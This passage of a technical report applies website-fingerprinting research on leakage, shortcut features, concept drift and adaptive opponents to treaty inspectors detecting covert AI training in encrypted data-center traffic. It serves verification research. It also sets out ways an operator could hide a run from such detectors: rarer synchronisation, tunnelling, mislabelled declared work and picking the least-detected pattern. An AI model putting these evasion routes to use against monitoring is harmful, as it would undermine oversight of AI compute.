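Shadbeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with Conflux, again training in Australia and testing in Canada. The F1 score of Deep Fingerprinting dropped from 0.939 to 0.379. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because they had to collect new traffic and choose 112 new pages, but the score clearly dropped because about 65% of the monitored traces contained less than half of the page load.

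Recall depended on which part of the page the guard saw as well as how much. Conflux gives priority to the faster circuit, so a guard with a quick connection to the user tends to carry the start of the page, which is the most distinctive part. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated such a guard by adding 128 milliseconds of delay to its competitors. The median share of the page it saw rose from about 42% to 76%, and Deep Fingerprinting's recall rose from 19% to 74% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Robust Fingerprinting worked better on fragments, and its recall rose from 52% to 88%. Nearly all the improvement came from traces in which the guard had seen the start of the page.

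### The same changes in a data center

The correspondences below are inference, with some support from what researchers have observed in real clusters.

| Change in website fingerprinting | Likely counterpart for an inspector | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A second tab | Several jobs sharing servers or links | LLMPrism had to separate jobs on a shared platform; the loss of accuracy is inference |
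| A different browser version | New training or communication software | Inference |
| A different city or connection | Switches and links from another vendor, or of another design | Inference |
| Training at the exit, testing at the entry | Training on one tap position and using another | Taps at different points see different traffic; the loss of accuracy is inference |
| Domain labels instead of page labels | "Forbidden training" as one class covering many kinds of job | Inference |
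| One path out of two | Taps on only some of the links | Inference |

Traffic on a shared cluster may be easier to separate than traffic from a browser with two tabs open. An inspector who can read the addresses on each flow can sort traffic by which machines are communicating, much as a Tor guard relay sorts it by circuit. LLMPrism did this on a working platform, though its grouping method would probably mistake two jobs spread over the same servers for one. If the operator sent everything between two racks through a single encrypted tunnel, the tunnel would hide those addresses, and the inspector would have the same problem as an internet provider trying to separate the traffic of several tabs.

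Software could change the traffic even if the work stayed the same. For example, machines can combine their gradients by passing data around a ring or collecting it through the branches of a tree. Both methods produce the same total, but they differ in the order and size of the transfers. A routine update that switched methods could affect a detector the way the change between browser versions affected the classifier in 2014.

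New hardware poses a similar risk. A faster network shortens each burst, and a faster chip shortens the gap between bursts. A detector tuned to a burst every six seconds could fail for the same reason as Robust Fingerprinting. A detector that looks for regular repetition at any interval should work better on new hardware, as should one trained on many kinds of cluster. The evidence from LLMPrism is not enough to confirm this, because it comes from a single company's platform.

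Moving the tap would probably reduce a classifier's accuracy more in a data center than it did in Tor. Tor's relays pass on nearly the same sequence of cells, with some delay and reordering, but the possible tap positions in a data center capture largely different traffic. An inspector would therefore need training data collected where the taps will be.

The dispute over Tor is most relevant to whether the inspector is looking for a declared job or a covert run. Shadbeh and colleagues let the attacker record the exact page in advance, which an inspector can do for a declared job but not for a covert run. An inspector who trains a classifier on staged examples of many different jobs is closer to the setup of Cherubin and colleagues, whose classes each covered every page on a site. Their lower scores are therefore the better guide for finding covert training, although an inspector has other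 advantages.

Partial coverage might harm treaty monitoring less than it harms website fingerprinting. Data centers usually provide several routes between servers and spread traffic across them, so taps on half the links might capture about half the data, although the operator decides which routes the traffic takes. A guard that misses the start of a page load cannot recover it, because it happens only once. A long training run repeats its step hundreds of thousands of times, so its rhythm might still be visible in whatever share of the traffic the taps recorded. The size of the job would be much harder to judge, since the inspector would see only some of the bytes and perhaps only some of the chips. Under a treaty with a computation threshold, an underestimate could make a forbidden run look lawful.

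## Data leakage and shortcut features

A classifier can score well on its test data without learning the task. One cause is data leakage, in which training gives the classifier information about the test data that it would not have in real use. Another is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of TCP timestamps, clock values that computers can attach to their packets. These may identify a mobile app in one dataset but are useless once devices randomize or disable them.

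Most of the evidence comes from research on encrypted traffic classification, the task of identifying which app, website or malicious program produced some traffic. Many of these classifiers read packet headers as well as packet sizes and times. Headers are mostly unencrypted because the network needs them to deliver the packets.

### One connection on both sides of the split

Suppose a researcher records 100 connections, each from a known app, and wants to train a classifier to identify the app from a single packet. Each packet's header contains the addresses and port numbers of the two machines. These stay the same throughout a connection. The header also contains a sequence number, which lets the receiver put the data in order. This number starts at an unpredictable value between zero and about 4.3 billion and rises by one for each byte sent. If a video call starts at 2,000,000,000 and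 sends a megabyte, all the packets it sends have numbers between 2,000,000,000 and 2,001,000,000.

The researcher now shuffles the packets from all 100 connections and puts 80% in the training data and 20% in the test data. If the video call sent 1,000 packets, about 800 are in the training data, and the classifier learns that a sequence number just above two billion means a video call. Different connections rarely have overlapping ranges of sequence numbers, so this rule correctly labels nearly all of the call's roughly 200 packets in the test data. But the next video call will start at a different number, so the rule won't help identify it.

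In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on such identifiers alone, using only the two port numbers and the sequence number of each packet in ISCXVPN, a widely used collection of traffic from apps such as Skype and Netflix. The classifier identified the right app 93.3% of the time.

The remedy is to keep all packets from one connection on the same side of the split. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, compared this split with a random one while varying how many packets they kept from each connection. With one packet per connection, the two splits gave almost the same accuracy, because no connection could appear on both sides. The gap grew as they kept more packets, and reached 17.8 percentage points on ISCXVPN when they kept them all.

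The effect can be much larger. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) retested models that first learn from unlabelled traffic, much as language models learn from text, and then train on labelled examples. Developers had reported accuracies of up to 98%, and had split the data by packet for four of the eight earlier models reviewed. Zhao and colleagues had the models identify 120 websites from single packets, with all packets from a connection kept in either the training set or the test set. The earlier models' accuracy barely reached 40%. It fell below 30% when only a small final classifier was trained on the labelled examples, which suggests that the models had learned little of use from the unlabelled traffic. A simple conventional classifier did at least as well as any of them.

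Website-fingerprinting studies mostly avoid this problem, because they treat a whole page load as one sample and usually ignore addresses and sequence numbers.

### Removing the identifiers

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove the suspected fields and see how far the score falls. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 such experiments in *SoK*, a systematic review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, each time overwriting certain fields, then retraining and retesting the model. They tested two leading models, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ten websites from each of two datasets, CipherSpectrum and CSTNET-TLS1.3. Both datasets contain traffic protected by TLS 1.3, the current web encryption standard.

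They tried 12 ways of cutting traffic into samples, some of which could put parts of the same connection in both the training and the test data. They also ran each model with the data preparation its developers had proposed. The table gives average accuracies.

| Samples | Fields overwritten | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 designs | None | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| All 12 designs | Addresses and ports | 0.51 | 0.62 |
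| Designs that can split a connection | Addresses and ports | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Designs that can split a connection | Addresses, ports, sequence numbers, packet IDs, checksums | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Designs that can split a connection | Addresses, ports, timestamps, window sizes | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Developers' own preparation | None | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Developers' own preparation | All of these, plus the server's name | 0.59 | 0.68 |

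Packet IDs and sequence numbers count up from a random start, and each packet's checksum depends partly on its ID. The window size, which is how much data the receiver reports to the sender that it can accept, varies with network congestion at the time of recording.

Removing shortcut features one at a time can hide how much a model depends on them, because a model that loses one shortcut may use another. When ET-BERT classified single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3 without addresses and ports, its accuracy was 0.97. Also removing the sequence-number group lowered accuracy to 0.96, and removing the timestamp group instead lowered it to 0.94. Removing both groups lowered it to 0.83.

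Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested whether models can find patterns in encrypted content, as some developers had claimed. YaTC's accuracy on encrypted content alone was about 0.30, and it stayed about the same when they replaced that content with random bytes of the same length, so the model had learned only from the length.

Hiding fields only in the test data can exaggerate how much a model relies on them. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a neural network with addresses hidden, and it scored 93.6%. When they also hid ports and sequence numbers, but only in the test data, it scored 50.2%. When they hid the same fields in training as well, it scored 91.1%. Much of the drop to 50.2% therefore came from testing the network on a kind of input it had never seen. The 91.1% score does not prove that the network had learned the task, because the inputs still included other fields that identify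 a connection, such as packet IDs.

Yu and colleagues got mixed results from the same comparison. YaTC's score fell from 99.4 to 88.4 when they erased addresses only in the test data, and retraining restored it fully. ET-BERT's score, on a different dataset, fell from 82.4 to 4.3, and retraining raised it only to 35.3.

### When sizes and times reveal the recording

An inspector who ignores headers and uses only packet sizes, directions and times may still encounter these shortcuts. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026) tested a model limited to this information and found that it could score well for the wrong reasons.

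One of their datasets, 5G Traffic, consists of 75 recordings from a mobile network, each of a single app. The model had to assign every connection to one of six kinds of service, such as online games or video calls. The other dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, covers four weeks of mixed traffic on a national research network. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| What the split kept together | 5G Traffic | CESNET-QUIC22 |
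|---|---|---|
| Each connection | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Each recording (one file or one day) | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| Each server's traffic | 0.637 | 0.588 |

In 5G Traffic, the recording a connection came from identifies the app. A simple classifier given only the recording's identity scored 0.983 when connections from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets, and zero when each recording was kept within one set. The main model never received the recording's identity, but packet sizes and times partly reveal it.

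Leakage may not explain the whole fall to 0.567, because the model was sometimes tested on unfamiliar apps as well as unfamiliar recordings. Some apps had only one or two recordings, so keeping each recording whole sometimes removed an app from the training data. In one split, for example, the game Roblox appeared only in the test data.

On CESNET-QUIC22, keeping each day's or each user's traffic on one side of the train-test split did not change the score. Holding out servers lowered it by 0.19, presumably because the model had learned patterns specific to particular servers. The right split depends on how the researchers collected the data, and Sharma and colleagues propose a quick test for choosing one. Before training the real model, the researcher trains a simple classifier on each identifier alone, then picks a split under which all these classifiers fail. If no such split exists, the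 data cannot support the claimed result.

They also tried, at five strengths, to train their model to discard whatever revealed the recording. Each time, the model's internal representation still revealed the recording about as well as the raw traffic data did.

Yu and colleagues found a similar problem with individual machines. They first split the data at random by connection, then held out every connection opened by certain machines. Under the second split, YaTC's score fell from 78.3 to 23.2 on ISCXVPN, and from 99.1 to 75.2 on USTC-TFC, a collection of malicious and ordinary traffic.

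Keeping recordings whole does not remove every shortcut either. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a classifier detected about 80% of attacks when the split kept recordings whole and about 94% when it did not. With calendar timestamps as a feature, it detected more than 99% under both splits, because the date revealed whether a connection was an attack, whichever recording it came from.

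### Leakage before the split

Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, examined a task close to an inspector's. Malicious software contacts its controller's server for instructions, and a detector has to find these connections among ordinary ones. They used 17,577 encrypted connections from 62 recordings of incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a tool popular with intruders. When they split the data, they kept all the connections from each recording together.

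One of their features was a short code that summarizes how a server replies at the start of an encrypted connection. They replaced each code with its frequency in the training data and gave codes absent from that data a zero. They deliberately repeated this with a common mistake, counting frequencies across the whole dataset before splitting it. The F1 score rose by 0.28, even though each recording was still entirely on one side of the split.

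The 0.28 figure cannot be relative to the scores in their results. Models using only information from the start of the connection scored 0.762 and 0.829 there, and adding 0.28 to either would exceed the maximum F1 of 1. The figure must come from some other version of the model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The same mistake would be easy to make with a training detector, for example by scaling packet sizes using an average that includes the test data.

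The server codes were also a shortcut feature. One model weighted them more heavily than any other feature from the start of the connection, but many codes belonged to a single intrusion campaign and did not help with a new one.

Counting connections also made the data look larger and more balanced than it was. Malicious connections made up 55.1% of the total, but many of them linked the same two machines. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues grouped connections by recording, source, destination and port, they got 2,132 groups, only 4.2% of them malicious. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.878, but labeling every connection malicious would have scored 0.711.

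### When an identifier is legitimate evidence

Some researchers keep addresses in their data on purpose. If a company wants to classify traffic on its own network, and its email always runs on the same server, that server's address is good evidence of email. Removing the address would make the classifier less accurate on that network. By the same argument, the score of 0.780 on CESNET-QUIC22 is the relevant one if the classifier will only encounter servers that were in its training data, and the score of 0.588 matters only if new servers appear.

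The argument holds as long as the identifier stays linked to the label, but on the open internet it often doesn't. Choi (2026) notes in *FlowCLIP* that services change addresses over time and that delivery networks can put several services behind one address.

In a data center, the link between an address and its workload could be stable for years. An operator might reserve some clusters for inference, declare this to the inspector and keep to it. A detector that learned which addresses belonged to those clusters would then be right every day, but it would only be repeating what the operator had already told the inspector. If the operator secretly trained a model on one of those clusters, the detector would still label the traffic as inference and miss the case it is meant to catch.

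The regular exchange of gradients is better evidence because the training method produces it wherever the job runs, though its exact timing and packet sizes depend on the equipment.

### Training on cluster A, inference on cluster B

Suppose a developer records ten training jobs on cluster A and ten inference jobs on cluster B, with 1,000 connections per job. Cluster A allows packets of up to 9,000 bytes, and cluster B allows only 1,500. The clusters' switches add different delays. The developer also recorded A at night, when it was free, and B during the day.

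A detector could label these 20,000 connections perfectly without learning anything about training. If every connection on A includes at least one packet above 1,500 bytes, the detector could label any connection with such a packet as training. Switch delay or the hour of recording might work just as well. If the inspector then used the detector elsewhere, it would raise an alarm on every connection from a cluster like A that was running inference and miss all covert training on a cluster like B.

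Splitting the data by connection does not reveal the problem. It prevents the detector from recognizing a connection it has already seen, but all connections in a cluster share the same packet size limit. Connections from both clusters appear in both the training and test sets, so the rule still works. The next table shows which shortcuts each split can expose when the data covers many clusters and operators, each with both kinds of work. It also shows what happens when the data covers only clusters A and B.

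| What the split keeps together | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts that can remain | Score with only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random packets) | None | All of them | 100% |
| Connection | Sequence numbers, port pairs | Settings and machines shared by one job | 100% |
| Job | Addresses and settings peculiar to one job | Packet size limit, switch delay | 100% |
| Cluster | Packet size limit, switch delay | The operator's usual software and recording methods | No valid test |
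| Operator | The operator's usual software and recording methods | Conditions common to all operators | No valid test |
| Date | Calendar timestamps, software versions in use at the time | Hour of day, if the recording schedule repeats | 100% |

Cluster A ran only training jobs and cluster B ran only inference, so splitting the data by cluster gives no valid test, because holding out either one would leave the detector with a single class to learn from. Splitting by operator is also impossible if one operator owns both clusters. Splitting by date tests how well a detector works on later traffic, but it leaves the hour of recording as a shortcut, since every training job ran at night. Because these splits expose different shortcuts, a careful developer would combine several, for example by testing on a new operator's clusters at a later date.

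Sharma and colleagues proposed a test that would catch the problem early. A classifier given only the cluster's name would score 100% under every feasible split, so the data cannot support any claim about detecting training.

The developer would have to collect new data, ideally by running the same training and inference jobs on both clusters at the same hours. If half the connections on each cluster then came from training, the packet-size rule would be right only half the time. If operators tended to build faster networks for training than for inference, the equipment would still predict the label even in data from many clusters.

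Software can help find shortcuts that nobody suspected. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa et al., 2026) describes a program that trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on a second one collected under different conditions. The program lists the features the classifier relies on most, then removes each in turn and retrains. It permanently drops the feature whose removal most improves the score on the second dataset, then repeats the process. In some tests this tripled accuracy under new conditions. It also exposed faulty checksums caused by the recording setup, which the researchers say had gone unnoticed. However, the program can only find shortcuts that fail on the second dataset. If the developer collected that dataset from another pair of clusters, one running training and the other inference, with the same packet size limits as the first pair, the program would miss the packet-size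 rule.

In the power-reading experiments described earlier, Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole AI models, and Rahman and Tajdari held out runs. Neither result shows how well power reading would work in another operator's data center.

The stricter splits also leave fewer independent cases. The 20,000 connections in the example come from only two clusters, and recording another million from the same clusters would not add any independent cases. If a detector made no mistakes on ten clusters it had never seen, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 26% of similar clusters.

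## Concept drift

A classifier that learned its task without leakage or shortcuts will still get worse over time, because its filters and threshold stay fixed after training while the traffic it has to recognise keeps changing. Researchers call this change concept drift.

### How fast fingerprints go stale

Web pages change routinely as editors replace stories, advertisers replace pictures and designers rearrange the layout. Juarez and colleagues loaded Google's German home page 40 times over three days in February and found that the traces clustered around two clearly different sizes. The larger traces came from a version of the page with a drawing for Valentine's Day. A classifier trained the week before would have had no example of that version.

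They also trained a classifier on one crawl of the 100 popular home pages used in their other tests, then tested it on later crawls of the same pages, up to 90 days afterwards. Accuracy had dropped below 50% by the first later test, on day 9, so the results don't show whether the loss was gradual or sudden. Even on fresh crawls, the classifier usually scored only 60% to 80%. The other classifiers they tried lost accuracy over time in a similar way.

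Shadbeh and colleagues tested newer attacks over six months in an open-world setting. A computer in the United Kingdom loaded the monitored pages at the start, after two months and after six months, and the researchers collected new traffic from real Tor users each time. They trained the attacks and set the thresholds using only the initial data. The table gives precision for ten unmonitored visits per monitored visit.

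| Attack | F1 at the start | F1 after 2 months | F1 after 6 months | Recall, start to 6 months | Precision, start to 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 | 0.955 to 0.673 | 0.989 to 0.857 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 | 0.950 to 0.580 | 0.985 to 0.836 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 | 0.941 to 0.546 | 0.972 to 0.812 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 | 0.957 to 0.558 | 0.974 to 0.702 |
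| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 | 0.908 to 0.482 | 0.946 to 0.632 |

Every attack lost more recall than precision. Deep Fingerprinting missed or misnamed 5% of monitored visits at the start and 42% six months later.

The attacks in the 2026 study degraded much more slowly than the classifier in the 2014 study, but the tests differed in several ways. Juarez and colleagues monitored the most popular home pages, which tend to change often, while Shadbeh and colleagues chose pages from sites ranked below the top 10,000. The later study also used at least 200 training visits per page, compared with 36 in the earlier one. Neither study's rate of degradation can be assumed to hold for other targets.

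Shadbeh and colleagues take the smaller loss of precision as a sign that alarms remain mostly reliable, which is reasonable at the ratio they tested. But the false positive rate of Robust Fingerprinting rose from near zero by about 0.8 percentage points, and that increase matters much more when targets are rare. Calculated from the published figures, its precision would fall from at least 45% to about 8% for a target that makes up one visit in a thousand.

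### Robust to time but not to a new network

Robust Fingerprinting's performance declined least over the six months, but it was one of the two attacks that failed when Shadbeh and colleagues trained them in Australia and tested them in Canada. Deep Fingerprinting still worked well after the change of network, but its performance declined faster over time. The researchers conclude that robustness to time and robustness to a change of network are distinct.

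Robust Fingerprinting counts packets in time slots, which made it sensitive to network delay. The slots may also explain why it lost accuracy slowly over time, because a new picture on a page may change the packet counts in only some of them.

An inspector's detector of AI training would have to cope with an unfamiliar operator's cluster and with changes over time, both at once. A good result in a test of one is little evidence of how the detector will handle the other. Shadbeh and colleagues kept the vantage point fixed in their ageing test, so their results do not show how much accuracy an old classifier would lose on a new network.

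### Testing in the order of events

A developer can miss the effect of drift by mixing old and new data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed this with programs that detect malicious Android apps. It retested two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malicious apps in both the training and the test data.

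| Order of the data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps taken from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malicious apps come in families of similar programs. When a developer mixes apps from different dates across the training and test data, the training data is likely to include at least one member of every family, which makes the others easy to recognise. Testing on apps older than the training data has a similar effect, because the training data may include later versions of the old malware. In use, a detector is also exposed to families that did not exist when its developer trained it.

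Every training example must therefore be older than every test example. Pendlebury and colleagues credit this rule to earlier researchers and add that harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a recent Android function.

The order of the data also changed which classifier looked best. With the dates mixed, Drebin and a deep-learning classifier scored about the same. In a time-ordered test over two years, Drebin did better for the first few months, but the deep-learning classifier did better overall. The right choice therefore depends on how soon the user can retrain.

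Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to five years of Android apps and to malicious Windows programs and PDF files. Drift was less pronounced for the Windows programs and PDFs, so a developer cannot assume that a drift rate measured in one field holds in another.

For a detector of AI training, the equivalent mistake would be to train it on recordings from 2026 and test it on recordings from 2024. Many 2024 methods would still be in use in 2026, so the training data would probably include them and the test would contain nothing new. A valid test would train the detector on 2024 recordings and report its score for each later month. The training jobs and lawful workloads would also have to come from the same months. Even then, the score would cover only changes during the test period.

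### Keeping a classifier up to date

The simplest remedy for drift is to record the targets again and retrain the classifier. Juarez and colleagues estimate the number of recordings needed by multiplying the number of pages, the number of versions of each page that differ enough to confuse the classifier, and the number of visits to each version. They divide the work each update takes by the number of days before the pages change again to get the average work per day.

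They suggest that the cost could be prohibitive even for attackers with large resources. This is plausible for thousands of pages but less so for a short list. Suppose an attacker monitors 100 pages in five versions each and records 40 visits to each version, at 25 seconds a visit. One computer could make the 20,000 visits in about six days.

Retraining is harder when someone has to work out the label of each new example. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much labelling a malware detector needs. Each month they chose the apps the classifier was least certain about, added them to the training data with their true labels, and retrained. They scored the result by averaging F1 over the 24 months. The last column uses an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 apps a day.

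| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over two years | Average F1 for Drebin | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 9 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 45 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 225 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 900 |

Labelling 1% of the apps achieved more than half of the possible improvement, while labelling all of them would have taken longer than the two years. An inspector with limited site visits could likewise ask about the hours of traffic that the detector classifies with the least confidence. However, this would not reveal a covert run that the detector confidently labels as inference, because the inspector would never ask about those hours.

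Cherubin and colleagues updated their classifier after every trace. They trained a neural network once to turn each trace into a short list of numbers, so that visits to the same site gave similar lists. A simpler classifier stored the average list for each site and assigned a new trace to the site with the closest average. After each prediction, it updated the average for the correct site. The attacker could also add a new site without retraining the neural network.

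To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues averaged all past visits instead of storing the most recent ones, so their design adapts slowly when a page changes. After 10,000 visits to the old version of a page, 100 visits to a new version would move the average only about 1% of the way from the old version to the new one. As future work, they suggest giving recent visits more weight. Each of their experiments ran for only a week, so the results show that continuous learning is practical but not how well it copes with months of drift.

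A developer can also look for features that change slowly. Cherubin and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that a neural network like theirs, from the Triplet Fingerprinting attack, can stay effective for years. Bahramali and colleagues tested this attack and their own across a five-year gap. With 20 labelled examples per site, Triplet Fingerprinting was right 51% of the time, and their attack, first trained on artificially altered traces, was right 72% of the time. Better features reduced the need for new labels, but both attacks still used labelled examples to adapt to the newer data.

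### How AI training traffic is changing

Nobody appears to have measured how the accuracy of a network-based training detector changes over time. The changes below are well known in AI engineering, but their effects on a detector are inferred.

Traffic seems fairly stable within a single run, judging by the recurring blocks reported in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*. Larger changes are likely between runs, when a developer adopts a new model design, software or hardware. A detector might therefore work well for months and then miss the next run.

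One change is in the parallelism scheme, which is how developers divide the work among machines. In a common scheme called fully sharded data parallelism, each machine stores only a share of the parameters and fetches the rest as it needs them. This spreads the traffic over the whole step, so a detector that expects one large burst followed by a quiet period could miss it.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. They send each token to only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. The experts are often on different machines, which exchange data at many points in every step, in amounts that depend on which experts the tokens need. LLMPrism, the diagnostic program described earlier, treats varying flow sizes as a sign of gradient exchange, so it could misclassify expert traffic. Experts also exchange data when a finished model is run, so lawful inference spread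 over many servers may look more like training than it used to.

Developers have also devoted a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, which includes long stretches of inference. A detector trained on older runs could miss much of this training.

New network hardware can move traffic out of an inspector's reach. NVIDIA's recent rack systems connect 72 GPUs through NVLink, while its earlier servers typically connected eight. Data that once passed between servers can now stay inside the rack, on links that Baker and colleagues consider very difficult to tap. Models also keep growing, and their traffic bursts grow with them, so a detector tuned to one generation's burst sizes could misclassify traffic from the next.

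The most serious change for an inspector may be a shift to training methods that synchronise less often. In these methods, each group of machines trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results, rather than combining gradients at every step. If the groups in Scher and Thiergart's Llama 3.1 example exchanged the same amount of data only once every 500 steps, average traffic in each direction would fall from 131 to about 0.26 gigabytes per second, and the exchanges would be about 52 minutes apart. An hour of traffic between the groups would contain only one or two exchanges, too few to show a rhythm. Taps inside a group might still record regular steps.

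### Drift in lawful work and drift in training

Changes in lawful workloads mainly add false alarms, while changes in training mainly add misses. The earlier example of 500 clusters and one violator shows how much each could matter.

Suppose a new kind of lawful inference spreads to 50 of the clusters and sets off the detector every hour. The rule that flags a cluster after 12 alarms in 24 hours would flag all 50 along with the violator, so only 2% of flagged clusters would be violators. The detector would be almost useless, even though it would recognise training as well as before.

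Suppose that lawful work stays the same but training changes, so the detector catches only 60% of the violator's hours instead of 95%. If the misses are independent, the rule would still flag the violator on nearly nine days in ten. But if the violator adopts a method that the detector cannot recognise, the detector may miss every hour, and combining more hours will not help.

An inspector would soon notice a change in lawful work, because the number of alarms would jump and investigations would show that they were false. A change in covert training would take longer to notice because the alarms would stop, as they also would if nobody were cheating. The website-fingerprinting attacks became less accurate over time mostly in this less visible way, by missing targets. An operator could also change its traffic on purpose to cause such misses.

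The mix of lawful work can change even if each job stays the same. Cherubin and colleagues compared the 100 sites that users of their relay visited most on one day with the top 100 on each of the next 14 days. On any later day, up to 24 of the original sites had dropped out of the top 100. The mix of work in a cloud data center could change similarly as customers come and go, and a detector tested on last year's customers might have a different false positive rate on this year's.

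The method Kimpson tested avoids part of the problem of concept drift. It models only declared work, so it does not go out of date when training methods change. But any change in lawful work can set off alarms until the inspector records that work again.

### Where an inspector would get new labels

Someone who fingerprints websites can get new labelled traces at any time by loading the page again. Cherubin and colleagues collected theirs from an exit relay, so they did not have to trust the users. An inspector monitoring encrypted traffic has no equivalent source of labels. The simplest way to find out what a cluster was doing at a given time is to ask its operator, but the operator is the party under suspicion.

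Continuous learning is risky under these conditions. If an operator declares a covert run as inference and the inspector adds its traffic to the training data with that label, each update would teach the detector to accept the run. Kimpson's method needs recordings of declared work, which could be mislabeled in the same way. The inspector would need to check at least a sample of the operator's labels before using them, for example by rerunning some of the declared code.

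The inspector could stage training runs on friendly hardware instead. These need not last weeks, because an hour at six seconds a step contains about 600 steps. Getting enough of the right equipment would be difficult, since the Llama 3.1 run used 16,384 chips. The inspector would also have to know the latest methods, which companies may keep secret for commercial reasons even if they are complying with the treaty.

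Reliable labels may also arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their collection at the end of 2016 partly because antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious. If a whistleblower revealed a covert run a year after it ended, the inspector would have a genuine example, but the operator might be using different hardware and software by then.

A treaty that permits some training would make this easier, because declared runs would give the inspector current examples from the operators' own equipment. Operators would also have less reason to lie about permitted runs. The examples would go out of date only if operators used newer methods for covert runs than for declared ones.

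## A monitored party that adapts

The changes in traffic described so far have ordinary causes, such as new software or a different mix of customers. An operator that wants to hide a training run can also choose how to run it, and has a strong incentive to pick the method the detector recognises least well. A detector's average score is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would catch such an operator.

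### The average and the weakest case

Suppose a developer tests a detector on five ways of organising covert training, each of which produces different traffic. The figures below are invented and give the chance that the detector catches a run after combining the results from all of the run's windows, assuming that the taps capture all the traffic.

| Pattern | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| A | 99% |
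| B | 98% |
| C | 97% |
| D | 95% |
| E | 40% |
| Mean of the five | 86% |
| Lowest of the five | 40% |

The mean is the right figure for a violator who picks a pattern at random. For a violator who knows the detector's weak spot and can use pattern E, the right figure is the adaptive rate, 40%. If pattern E were too slow or expensive to use, the adaptive rate would be 95%.

The mean also depends on how many recordings the developer made of each pattern. If only one recording in 20 came from pattern E, the same detector would average 94%. Perfect detection of the other four patterns would raise the mean in the table to 88% but leave the adaptive rate at 40%. The 40% may also be too high, because the operator might have a pattern that the developer never tested.

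Averages in website fingerprinting hide weak cases like this. In Overdorf and colleagues' study of onion services, where accuracy averaged about 80%, each of the three classifiers recognised its five worst sites in at most four of 70 visits. At the other extreme, a site running SecureDrop, software that lets whistleblowers contact journalists, had an F1 score of 0.99. Overdorf and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge a defense by its effect on individual sites, since it could lower an attack's average accuracy and still leave some sites unprotected.

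Shadbeh and colleagues found a smaller group of weak cases, six of the 103 pages, on which Deep Fingerprinting never reached 75% recall even with 200 training visits per page. These included a regional gaming platform, a non-governmental organisation's page and a technical reference page. The researchers suggest that real Tor users may have visited these pages while the relay was recording background traffic. The classifier would then have trained on some visits to these pages that were labelled as unmonitored.

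The count of six may not be stable. In another analysis of the same classifier, at a false positive rate of about 0.5%, the error rate was below 25% for more than 97% of the pages, so at most three pages had a recall under 75%.

Nobody had chosen these sites and pages to defeat a classifier, but the power-reading experiments described earlier did include deliberate disguise. For an operator able to use the hardest disguises, the relevant result is the worst-case recall of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, 43%, not its overall recall.

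### Limits that apply to every classifier

Newer classifiers have weakened privacy defenses that researchers once judged strong against older classifiers, so an evaluation of an attack or a defense holds only for the opponents tested. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore proposes testing each defense against five attacks and reporting the best score any of them achieves. It adds estimates that do not depend on a particular classifier, because a defense tuned to defeat known attacks can seem safer than it is.

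*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) developed one such estimate. If an attacker measures only how long a page takes to load, and two pages have overlapping ranges of loading times, the best strategy is to name whichever page is more likely to take the observed time. This will sometimes be wrong, because either page can produce a time in the overlap. The error rate of this strategy is called the Bayes error, and no classifier using only that measurement can have a lower one.

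Calculating the Bayes error directly would require the true distribution of loading times, which nobody has. Cherubin estimates a lower limit from a very simple classifier, which gives each new trace the label of the most similar trace in the training data. If there are L equally common pages and this nearest-neighbor classifier has an error rate of E, then with enough data

lowest possible error ≥ ((L − 1) / L) × (1 − √(1 − L × E / (L − 1)))

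With two pages and a nearest-neighbor error of 18%, for example, no classifier using the same features can have an error below 10%.

Cherubin applied this method to 100 pages, each loaded 90 times over Tor. The lower limit on an attacker's error rate was 6.2% for ordinary Tor traffic and 69% for traffic protected by Tamaraw, the strongest defense in that test. Random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

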